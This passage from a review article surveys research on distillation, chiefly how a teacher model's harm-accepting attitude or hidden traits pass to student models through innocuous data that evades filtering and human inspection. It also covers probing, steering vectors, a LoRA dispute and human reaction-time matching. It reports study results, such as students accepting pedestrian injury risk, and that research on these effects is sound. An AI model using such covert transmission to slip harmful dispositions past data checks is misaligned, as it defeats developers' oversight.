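Researchers can reuse the teacher's probe on the student or train a new one. A reused probe only fits if the two models have the same width, and it checks for the concept in the same direction as in the teacher. If it doesn't find the concept, the student may have lost it or may represent it in another direction, which makes no difference to the student's answers. A new probe can find the concept in any direction, so its success shows that the information is there, but not that the student represents it as the teacher does. Its failure is harder to interpret, because the concept might be in another layer or in a form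 that a weighted sum can't pick out.

A probe's accuracy on the student is evidence that a concept came from the teacher only if it exceeds the right baselines. If a probe for emotion is 90% accurate on the student both before and after distillation, the student's concept of emotion may not have come from the teacher. A model of the same size trained without a teacher, as in Kang and Kim's study, shows what the student would have learned anyway. A classifier given only the wording, like the one Garg used, is just as necessary.

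How to interpret a probe's accuracy also depends on where its labels come from. Suppose the probe predicts whether a user is distressed. If the teacher supplied the labels, high accuracy means the student has the information needed to match the teacher's judgements, including the wrong ones. If users supplied them, high accuracy means the student has information about the users themselves. After distillation, accuracy on the teacher's labels could rise while accuracy on the users' labels falls, and an experimenter who used only the teacher's labels would report a success.

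Finally, a probe may detect a concept that has no effect on the answers, so an experimenter would also have to try steering, or disable components as Haskins and Adams did.

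## Whether a teacher's attitudes towards people pass to its student

A student can share its teacher's concepts about people without sharing its attitudes towards them. In *Imprinting* (October 2026), Tang and Yen ran the closest test of whether distillation passes on such attitudes. They gave two copies of one teacher opposite attitudes to human harm, then trained students on each copy's correct answers to ordinary science questions. When the students had to choose between an operational goal and people's safety, those trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers chose safety much less often than the others.

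### Two teachers that differ in one attitude

Tang and Yen trained two copies of Qwen3-32B to complete 22 short scenarios, each of which stops at a decision and has two possible endings. One begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". In the cautious ending, the speaker delays the change until the risk is gone. In the other, the speaker treats two percent as low enough to proceed. One copy learned the cautious endings and the other learned the harm-accepting ones. During training, the researchers also pushed each copy's activations towards the ending it was not supposed to give, so that it had to learn the intended ending despite this push. A control copy learned 22 neutral habits, such as giving distances in metres.

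The result was measured with ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and must choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model avoids the risk. Other scenarios endanger only property, so the sensible choice is usually to pursue the goal. Control pragmatism is the share of those scenarios in which the model pursues the goal. A model that avoids every risk would score well on harm avoidance and badly on control pragmatism.

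The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of the scenarios, the harm-accepting copy in 24.9%, the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3% and the control in 48.6%. The copies' scores for knowledge, reasoning and refusing harmful requests did not differ significantly from the original's, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the change in how often the model avoided harm.

The teachers then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 in science and technology. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that all four versions could answer correctly. For each question, they took one correct worked solution from each of three teachers: the original, the harm-accepting copy and the harm-avoiding copy. The three resulting datasets had the same questions, contained no harmful requests or refusals, and differed only in how the teachers had worded and reasoned through their solutions.

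The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. None of them shares a base model with the teacher, although Qwen2.5 comes from the same developer. Their harm avoidance, in per cent, was as follows:

| Student | Before distillation | After original teacher | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
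| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

The three teachers rank in the same order for every student. The gap between the last two columns is 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.5 for Granite. When Tang and Yen repeated the training twice with different random seeds, the gaps were smaller (18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite) but still large. All of these teachers' students also did better on science questions they had not seen, though the improvement for Granite was not statistically significant.

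Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before, though less often than students of the original teacher. The original teacher, which had not been trained towards either attitude, raised its students' harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points. This may be the most relevant result for ordinary distillation, since developers seldom choose a teacher for its attitude to harm. Part of the rise could come from students learning to reason more thoroughly about any decision, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the teacher's attitude.

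The harm-avoiding teacher's students became more cautious in general, not only more protective of people. They were also more reluctant to sacrifice property when nobody was in danger. Control pragmatism, which measures this willingness to sacrifice property, fell from 93.5% to 85.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 94.7% to 81.7% for Granite.

### Where the effect was weak

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two copies of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers. These differed in harm avoidance by 27 points, close to the 31 points between the two Qwen3 copies. But their students differed by only 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Nobody has explained the difference. A close relationship between teacher and student doesn't seem to explain it, since Ministral comes from the same company as the teachers but showed a smaller effect than Qwen2.5.

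The attitude also didn't extend to refusing harmful requests. On two standard refusal tests, the students' ranking did not consistently match their teachers'. On one, Qwen2.5 complied with 12.5% of harmful requests before distillation and 20.5–22% afterwards, whichever Qwen3 teacher it had. So distillation weakened its refusals, but the teacher's attitude to harm made no clear difference. The students learned something fairly close to what their teachers had learned from the 22 scenarios.

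In another test, an agent under pressure could switch to a tool whose name described a harmful action. Students of the harm-accepting teacher did this more often than students of the harm-avoiding one. This is weaker evidence than the ManagerBench results, since most of the difference for Qwen2.5 came from one student calling tools of any kind more often, and the result for Granite depended on how the researchers scored unfinished runs.

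### Scores alone can pass on the attitude

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores what the student writes, with Qwen2.5 and Granite as students and the same 6,943 questions. Over three runs, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in an average of 28.4% of scenarios when trained with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% when trained with the harm-avoiding one. Granite's averages were 33.4% and 42.5%. The difference between teachers was statistically significant in every run when the students reasoned before answering.

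These gaps are less than half as large as those from the teachers' text. For Qwen2.5, the harm-avoiding teacher had almost the same effect as the original (35.5%), so the harm-accepting teacher produced nearly all of the difference. Granite also lost accuracy on unseen science questions in every run, so it acquired some of the attitude without the skill distillation was meant to teach. A developer could not have prevented this by inspecting the teacher's text, because the students were not trained on any.

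### What later training removed

Developers usually train a model further after distillation, which could erase an unwanted attitude. Tang and Yen tested preference training, which shows the model pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. They trained students of the original and harm-accepting teachers on 5,000 general safety pairs.

Preference training raised harm avoidance in all four students. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher rose from 28.1% to 65.5%, well above the 44.7% at which the original teacher's student started. The original teacher's student rose to 72.5%, so the gap between the two shrank from 16.6 points to 7. For Qwen2.5 the gap hardly changed, from 14.6 points to 12.8. Training on pairs written in the style of ManagerBench did not close the gap either. Preference training can therefore bring a student up to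 a fixed standard while the choice of teacher still affects its score.

Another common method, fine-tuning the students to imitate 5,000 safe responses, backfired. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in every case, and compliance with harmful requests rose to at least 60% on one test. Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's worked better. Once half had been replaced, the Qwen2.5 student was statistically indistinguishable from one trained only on the original teacher's answers, while the Granite student needed three-quarters to be replaced.

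### Learning to love owls from numbers

Imprinting extends an earlier result. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This student began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

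The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect of training on numbers therefore depends on which model wrote them.

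A misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, also passed that tendency to its students through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also occurred with code and with worked mathematics, where they kept only correct and harmless-looking solutions. They searched the data by hand and with language models, but neither method reliably revealed the trait.

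Transfer depended strongly on the base model. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students built on the same model, but not students built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. According to the *Nature* paper, transfer therefore requires the teacher and student to have the same base model or behaviourally matched ones.

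### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

1. Let *θ*<sub>0</sub> be the shared starting weights. The teacher has since changed slightly and now has weights *θ*<sub>0</sub> + *Δ*. The change *Δ* contains its new trait.
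2. For an input *x*, let the matrix *J* describe how the model's logits respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by approximately *JΔ*.
3. Train the student to reduce half the squared difference between the two sets of logits. One gradient step of size *η* changes its weights by *s* = *ηJ*<sup>⊤</sup>*JΔ*.
4. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with *Δ*:

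$$\Delta\cdot s=\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as a penalty for failing to name the owl. Then *Δ* points in a direction that lowers this loss, and a student step with a positive component along *Δ* lowers it too, whatever *x* means.

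The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix relates changes in its weights to changes in its logits, and the product above can have either sign. The teacher's change and the student's step must also be small, because the argument treats the network as linear near *θ*<sub>0</sub>. Finally, the trait must affect the teacher's outputs for *x*, because nothing passes to the student if *JΔ* is zero.

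The theorem guarantees that the student moves toward the teacher, but not by how much. A step at 89 degrees to *Δ* would satisfy it while teaching the student almost nothing. The theorem also does not strictly cover the owl experiment, because an instruction changes none of the teacher's weights and the student takes many steps.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, studied what happens over many steps. In place of an instruction they added a known vector to the teacher's activations, and the student had to recover that vector from number sequences. Some components of the vector affect the numbers strongly and others barely at all. If *λ* is the strength of a component's effect, the student has recovered this fraction of it after *k* steps:

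$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

With *η* = 1, the student recovers a component of strength 1 in one step. It recovers 1% of a component of strength 0.01 after one step and 63% after a hundred. So the first step can point in quite a wrong direction, and later steps gradually correct it.

This works well when the student sees the teacher's full probabilities. A few hundred sequences were then enough to recover the vector almost exactly. A student that saw only sampled numbers recovered it much less accurately, even with tens of thousands of sequences, because the later steps amplified random sampling errors along with the weak components. The student in this experiment could learn only a single vector, which is much easier than adjusting a whole network. Still, the result suggests that matching a teacher's probabilities could pass on a trait with far less data than the experiments on sampled numbers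 needed.

### Divergence tokens

In text, the signal seems to lie partly in a small number of positions. Given the same unfinished solution, Tang and Yen's two teachers nearly always have the same most likely next token. A divergence token is one ranked most likely by the teacher that wrote the solution but not by the other teacher. These tokens made up about 2% of positions in the imprinting data.

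Tang and Yen trained new students with these positions excluded from the loss, so that the students received no training signal for them. As a control, they excluded the same number of randomly chosen positions. The gap in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers, in percentage points, was:

| Student | Nothing excluded | Random positions excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
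| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Two per cent of the tokens therefore account for a large share of the effect, particularly in Granite. The students' accuracy on science questions did not change significantly. Schrodi and colleagues earlier found that excluding divergence tokens removed most of the transfer through number sequences. Here much of it remained, so other tokens in the worked solutions must also carry the signal.

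Most divergence tokens look innocuous, and the most common are punctuation, formatting symbols and words such as "the". The words that best distinguish the teachers are "spread", "how", "rather", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting one, and "hold", "outcome", "held" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. Tang and Yen point out that none of these is explicitly about safety, but most of them, or close variants, occur in the 22 training scenarios. The harm-accepting endings include "round the risk down", and the harm-avoiding ones include "hold the change". The teachers evidently acquired some vocabulary together with their attitude. This suggests that their physics solutions were less free of meaning than lists of numbers, though it doesn't explain why a student trained on a solution containing "hold" should later protect pedestrians. A teacher that acquired its attitude in another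 way might leave different or fewer traces.

Tang and Yen found that paraphrasing the solutions did not remove the teacher's influence, though it changed the wording that may carry the signal. They had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the solutions, then trained students on the results. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained the more careful one. The choice of rewriter could also affect the student. Ministral was the least harm-avoiding of the three models before distillation, and when it did the rewriting, Qwen2.5 ended up less careful than before training, even with solutions from the harm-avoiding teacher.

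### A trait as a direction in the activations

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how a student turns it into a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations, on average, in a particular direction. The student never sees the instruction but learns to shift its own activations in nearly the same direction.

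They tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the cat direction from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers it generated no longer passed on the preference. Adding the direction without the instruction produced numbers that did pass it on. In the student, cancelling the learned shift removed more than half of the acquired preference, and adding the same shift to an untrained model produced the preference without any fine-tuning.

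This account explains how numbers can carry an unrelated trait. A direction for cats makes a model mention cats, but it also affects unrelated tokens in ways that depend on the network's wiring. Filtering removes every mention of cats but leaves these side effects. A student with the same wiring can reproduce them most easily by adopting the direction that caused them, which also makes it favor cats. Training a student with different wiring on the same numbers would not lead it to the cat direction. Blank and colleagues found some support for this account. When they added OLMo's own trait directions to the model, it became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had generated under the same traits.

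The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students could usually learn from numbers to prefer an animal if its direction strongly changed a model's stated preferences (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). For four animals the direction had no effect, and students learned to prefer none of them. By this reasoning, an attitude such as indifference to injury should pass most easily if the student already represents it as a single clear direction, but Blank and colleagues did not test one. They also acknowledge that one vector does not account for the whole effect, even for cats.

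### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments on open models fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weights *W*<sub>0</sub> stay fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to them:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the weight change can have, and *α* scales the change. LoRA saves memory, but a large developer may prefer full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight without a rank limit. If subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA, it matters much less in practice.

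Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning depends on fine-tuning with LoRA. In their tests on number sequences, the effect rose with LoRA rank and then fell. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. AI agents working independently on the problem found the same rise and fall, according to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

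Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the system prompt. Students trained with a prompt naming ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with one naming Qwen. This supports their view that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on traits, but it also means that a developer who tests with the wrong prompt could miss a strong trait.

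*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) disputed the central claim. It points out that the best learning rate depends on the rank. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the rise disappeared and the effect only declined as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

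Feng and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA. Full fine-tuning passed on the preference, though it took orders of magnitude more sequences than a rank-2 adapter needed. A rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference from 10,000 sequences, but with a penalty on large weight changes it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter. Low rank, the penalty and more data all limit the student's freedom to fit its data in a complicated way. Feng and colleagues suggest that this favours simple solutions, and that the simple solutions express the hidden preference. Their explanation fits well with Blank and colleagues' account, because a single steering vector would be a very simple solution.

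*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found that the effect persists at high rank. In students that can produce images, the log-probability of answers with the teacher's trait rose by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and by 3.42 nats at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did.

Feng and colleagues seem to be right that the effect is not an artefact of low-rank adapters, since it also appears without one. Their percentages should not be taken as typical, though, because they report each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait. Nief and colleagues are right that ordinary full fine-tuning on a modest amount of data passes on little or nothing through numbers, and many people will care about that case. The GPT-4.1 results do not help settle the question, because OpenAI does not disclose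 how its fine-tuning service works.

Tang and Yen trained all their students with LoRA at rank 64 and didn't try full fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed for a developer who fully fine-tunes a student on a very large dataset, because full fine-tuning should weaken the transfer and the additional data should strengthen it.

### Why a different base model may not protect the student

Imprinting found that the attitudes of Qwen3 teachers passed to Granite, a model from a different company. This appears to contradict the condition that teacher and student must share a base model. The result conflicts with the experiments on numbers, in which other base models mostly failed to learn the trait. It doesn't conflict with the theorem, which shows only that a shared starting point is sufficient for a small step in the teacher's direction.

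A likely explanation is that worked solutions in English carry signals that numbers cannot. Feng and colleagues review a similar case, known as phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a strong preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and a filter removes every answer that seems to reveal the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even when they have a different base model. Later work found that these answers did contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often recognise. Because the traces have a recognisable meaning, a student can learn from them without sharing the teacher's base model.

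The same may be true of imprinting. The harm-accepting teacher might be quicker to dismiss a small quantity or a side condition in a physics problem, and a student could generalise that habit to small risks. Nobody has shown this, but one could test it by asking judges who know about the two attitudes to identify which teacher wrote each solution. Better filtering might help if they succeeded, but if they failed, the explanation would have to be something that different model families share and that doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. There is some evidence for the second possibility, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models even with number sequences.

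For now, a developer can't rely on a student's different origin to keep out a teacher's attitudes.

### Repairing a distilled model

Distillation can lose wanted attitudes as well as pass on unwanted ones. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that distillation can weaken truthfulness and ethical judgement even when general performance holds up. One plausible reason they give is that the training text may contain few examples of either. However, they don't report the teachers' scores, so their results don't show whether the students had lost anything.

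What they do show is that a developer can adjust such a student without its original training data. For ethics, the developer supplies pairs of sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated". Training raises the probability of the acceptable sentence relative to the other, while keeping the model's weights and its predictions on ordinary text close to what they were. The method approximates the solution in one step:

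$$\theta\approx\theta_{distill}-\beta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{pref}$$

The gradient of *L<sub>pref</sub>* gives the direction that most improves the preference. The matrix *G* measures how much each change in the weights would disturb the model's ordinary predictions, and its inverse shrinks the disruptive changes. *β* sets the size of the step, and *λ* keeps the calculation stable.

They tried this on three GPT-2 students and three Qwen students with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Ethics scores improved by 5–9% and truthfulness scores by 2–6%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%.

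The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. The scores are log-odds, where lower is better, and the largest gain in truthfulness was from 5.25 to 4.93. The models are also tiny by current standards. Most importantly, the ethics test measures which of two sentences a model assigns the higher probability. A student could improve on this test and still accept a 5% risk of injury to meet a delivery target. The study offers a way to adjust what a student recognises as decent with few resources, but it doesn't show that the student will act on it.

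### Inheriting a tendency and inheriting knowledge

In one of Tang and Yen's examples, the two Granite students each ran a delivery fleet and could halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both listed the same benefits and the same risk, and noted that injuries could damage the company's reputation. The harm-accepting teacher's student chose the faster routes, noting that other companies already did this. The harm-avoiding teacher's student refused, on the grounds that even a 5% chance of injury is a serious ethical concern. This single example suggests that the students had the same information about the people involved but inherited different ways of weighing it.

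ManagerBench measures a tendency to accept or avoid harm, so a student could score exactly as its teacher does and know much less about who gets hurt, how badly, or what the people affected would have wanted. To separate the tendency from the knowledge, an experimenter would give the same students questions with answers collected from people, such as how serious pedestrians consider a given injury. If the students of harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers answered these equally well, only the tendency would have passed. Neither Tang and Yen nor Cloud and colleagues ran such a test.

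There is also reason to expect tendencies to pass through unrelated data more easily than knowledge does. If Blank and colleagues are right, a student that learns to love owls from numbers is amplifying a concept it already had, not learning what an owl is. Similarly, training on science solutions might make a student more or less willing to risk an injury, but it could hardly teach the student how a small religious community regards medical treatment if it didn't already know. A student has to learn that from text about those people, written by humans or by a teacher that describes them accurately.

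## Whether students match human data as well as their teachers do

A student can copy its teacher perfectly and still be wrong about people, and only data from people can reveal the error. To measure the effect of distillation, an experimenter therefore has to compare the teacher, the student and the student's starting model with the same human data. Without the starting model, the experimenter can't tell whether a student that matches the data poorly lost accuracy during distillation or never had it.

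### Reasoning length and human reaction times

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda and colleagues found that the length of this working predicts how long people take on the same problems. This holds both for problems within one type of task and across types of task.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether this match survives distillation. The first Chinese phrase refers to someone who tries to copy how people walk in Handan, fails, and forgets his own walk. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and six students, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. For each student, they also tested a starting model of the same family and size, which had learned to follow instructions but not to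 imitate R1.

The human data covered six tasks: arithmetic in numbers, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations such as who is taller than whom, and everyday judgements about causes. Between 24 and 310 people had solved each kind of problem. For every model and task, the researchers calculated

$$r=\mathrm{Corr}\big(\log C,\;\log RT\big)$$

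where *C* is the number of tokens the model wrote on a problem and *RT* is the human reaction time. They also made a profile of each model, which records the problems on which it wrote more or less than its own average for the task, and correlated the profiles with one another and with a human profile. The averages were:

| Models | Correlation with human times | Profile: match to people | Profile: match to R1 |
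|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | – |
| Six students | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Six starting models | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The students match people less well than both R1 and the starting models do, and they don't resemble R1 more closely than the starting models do. On a typical task, they produce about as many tokens as R1 in total but distribute them differently across problems.

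This would not have been apparent from accuracy. The students solved 90.0% of the problems on average, compared with 85.7% for the starting models. Most of the gain came from syllogisms and relations, and three of the six students scored slightly lower than their starting models on everyday judgements about causes.

### What the factor of 2.44 can explain

Hu and colleagues describe the students' behaviour with a "Linear Inflation Law". They divided each model's average token count by its accuracy, which gives roughly the number of tokens per correct answer. The students' values were close to 2.44 times those of their starting models, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.92. Hu and colleagues conclude that students lengthen everything they write by a fixed factor, whether the problem is easy or hard.

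A uniform increase in length can't explain the poorer match to people. If a starting model writes 50 tokens on an easy problem and 200 on a hard one, multiplying both by 2.44 gives 122 and 488, so the hard problem still gets four times as many. In logarithms, a fixed factor adds the same constant to every problem, which leaves a correlation unchanged. If the students had written 2.44 times as many tokens on every problem, their correlation with human times would still be 0.53.

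So the students must have lengthened some answers much more than others, in a pattern that doesn't match how long people take. For example, they may write several hundred tokens on an easy sum and only a few more on a difficult one. The factor of 2.44 describes averages over many problems, which hide such differences.

### Why imitation might miss the rule for thinking longer

Hu and colleagues begin their explanation with how the teacher, R1, learned to reason. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards those that reach the right answer. This process reinforces a long chain of working only if it helped, so the model gets some information about when extra thinking is worthwhile.

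In imitation training, the loss counts every token equally, so a filler phrase such as "let me check that again" matters as much as the step that solves the problem. The student learns that good answers contain a lot of checking, but not which checks made a difference or what happens when it stops too early or too late.

The account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it includes no student of the same size that learned by reinforcement. The results also suggest that reinforcement learning contributes less than the researchers claim. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.56 with human times, so most of R1's 0.64 doesn't seem to depend on R1's special training. R1's text also contains some information about when to think longer, since R1 writes more on harder problems. But most of that text dealt with mathematics and code, so the students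 may have learned a rule for those subjects that doesn't carry over to syllogisms or everyday causes.

### Six students and one teacher

The comparison with R1 is the weaker part of the evidence. R1 is much larger than any of the students, and a small model might match people less well even without distillation. The p-value for the drop from teacher to students is 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

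Comparing the students with their starting models removes the difference in size, and this comparison gives a p-value of 0.011. But that value and the reported *t* of −2.60 fit a test with about 70 degrees of freedom, the number that results from treating all 36 student results (six models on six tasks) and all 36 starting results as independent. They aren't independent, because each model contributes six results and all the students learned from the same teacher, so the evidence is weaker than 0.011 suggests.

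The starting models are also stand-ins for the students before training. Hu and colleagues chose instruction-tuned versions so that any difference would come from the reasoning text. But where DeepSeek began with the raw base model, the student and the instruction-tuned version were trained separately from that same base. Some of the gap between them might exist because instruction training improved the instruction-tuned version.

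The token counts have two smaller problems. They cover only the working for students but the whole response for starting models. Every model also answered each problem only once, always choosing the most likely next token. Small reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves when they do this, and a few very long answers would lower the students' correlations. Sampling several answers per problem would be an easy way to check.

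The result comes from one teacher and one set of students, and the size of the fall is uncertain, but these limits don't make the fall unlikely to be real.

### Does length measure effort?

The study also uses token counts to measure a model's effort, which is controversial. According to Hu and colleagues, Vankov and colleagues and, in a separate letter, Y. Hu argued in 2026 that the length of a model's working may reflect a habit of presentation rather than the computation a problem needs. De Varda and colleagues replied that length tracks recognised dimensions of difficulty. Hu and colleagues think length is informative in models trained by reinforcement but mostly reflects style in students that learned by imitation, so each side is right about one kind of model. This fits their data, but so would the simpler view that length always reflects both computation and style, with style playing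 a larger part in the students.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separates differences between problems from differences between attempts at the same problem, which a single correlation mixes together. Models and people both take longer on harder problems. On any one problem, however, models write more when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time when they get it wrong because they tend to give up when stuck. So a model whose output lengths correlate well with human times may still not resemble a person who is struggling.

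Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, set two open models from OpenAI to low, medium or high reasoning effort and found that the setting did not change how well they matched human times. This suggests that telling a model to write more doesn't by itself worsen the match. It is another reason to suspect that the students match less well because of how they divide their tokens between problems, rather than how many they write.

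The reaction-time study is evidence of how closely a model resembles people, but only indirect evidence of how well it can predict them, because solution length measures something about how the model itself works. A model could write equally long solutions to two sums and still predict that most pupils find one much harder. It could also write longer solutions to the problems that take people longer, without being able to predict which problems those are.

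Li, Chen and colleagues tested this directly with exam questions. The 32-billion-parameter student did worse than R1 and the general-purpose Qwen model, which is weak evidence that students match human data less well than their teachers do.

### Imitating reasoning about beliefs

In *Faithful Theory of Mind Distillation*, Gautam and Jha distilled theory of mind, or reasoning about what others believe and want, from a teacher with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1) into a student with 1 billion (Llama 3.2). The paper appeared in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

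They took 2,114 short scenarios from two existing datasets. For each, the teacher wrote a sound chain of reasoning with an answer, and also a plausible but deliberately flawed chain. The student first learned to imitate the sound chains. Then it went through preference training on the pairs, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)\right]$$

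Here *y*<sup>+</sup> is the sound chain and *y*<sup>−</sup> the flawed one. The student's current probability is *p*, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability at the end of the imitation stage. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the student makes the sound chain more probable, relative to the flawed one, than it was after imitation. Unlike imitation, which uses only good reasoning, this loss also trains the student to avoid flawed reasoning.

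| Student | Same answer as the teacher | Answer changes correctly with the character's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| After imitation and preference training | 40.0% | 12.5% |

The right-hand column comes from pairs of stories that differ only in whether a character knows about some event. Gautam and Jha report relative improvements of 14% and 66%, but each is a gain of only five percentage points. The paper doesn't give the size of the test, but all four scores are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if it had only 40 items. In that case, each improvement would amount to two more correct answers.

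Gautam and Jha say that imitation taught the student the format of the reasoning but lowered its accuracy. But they give no score for the student before training, so readers can't tell how large the drop was. Their "accuracy" measures agreement with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, as judged by another language model, rather than agreement with people.

The test with paired stories is more informative because the correct answer changes with what the character knows. Even the better student failed it 87.5% of the time. If each story has two plausible answers, a model that guessed at random would fail to get both stories in a pair right 75% of the time. The student had evidently learned to write about characters' beliefs without making much use of them in its answers.

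### Distilling human judgements on purpose

In both of these experiments, any human-like quality in the teacher was a by-product of other training. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, instead tried to pass human judgements from teacher to student. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work's publication in *Nature* that November. The study has an unusually good control, though it uses image models and concerns how people group objects, not what a model knows about people.

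The human data came from an odd-one-out task, in which people saw three pictures, such as a lizard, a dog and a fern, and chose the one that fit least well. The researchers used 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. People don't always agree, so even an ideal model could predict only about 66.7% of individual choices. Random guessing would predict 33.3%.

They proceeded as follows:

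1. They took an existing image model, SigLIP, as the teacher and adjusted its final representation with a linear transformation so that it predicted people's choices. They fitted it to estimated probabilities of each choice, so that it also learned where people are unsure. Its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They grouped about a million ordinary photographs into clusters by the teacher's representation. Then they drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
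3. For each set, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three possible pairs, according to how similar it considered them:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)+\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)+\exp(S_{jk}/\tau)}$$

4. They trained each student to match these probabilities, with a penalty on moving its weights *θ* far from their starting values *θ*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{KL}\big(q^{teacher}\,\|\,q^{student}\big)+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

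*S<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of pictures *i* and *j*, and *τ* controls how sharply the probabilities favour the most similar pair. There are only three options, so the distribution lacks a language model's long tail of improbable tokens, which contribute little to the KL.

For the control, Muttenthaler and colleagues distilled the same students from the same teacher but left out the first step. The two kinds of student differ only in whether the teacher had been fitted to people. Their accuracy in predicting human choices, in per cent, was:

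| Student | Before distillation | After original teacher | After human-fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
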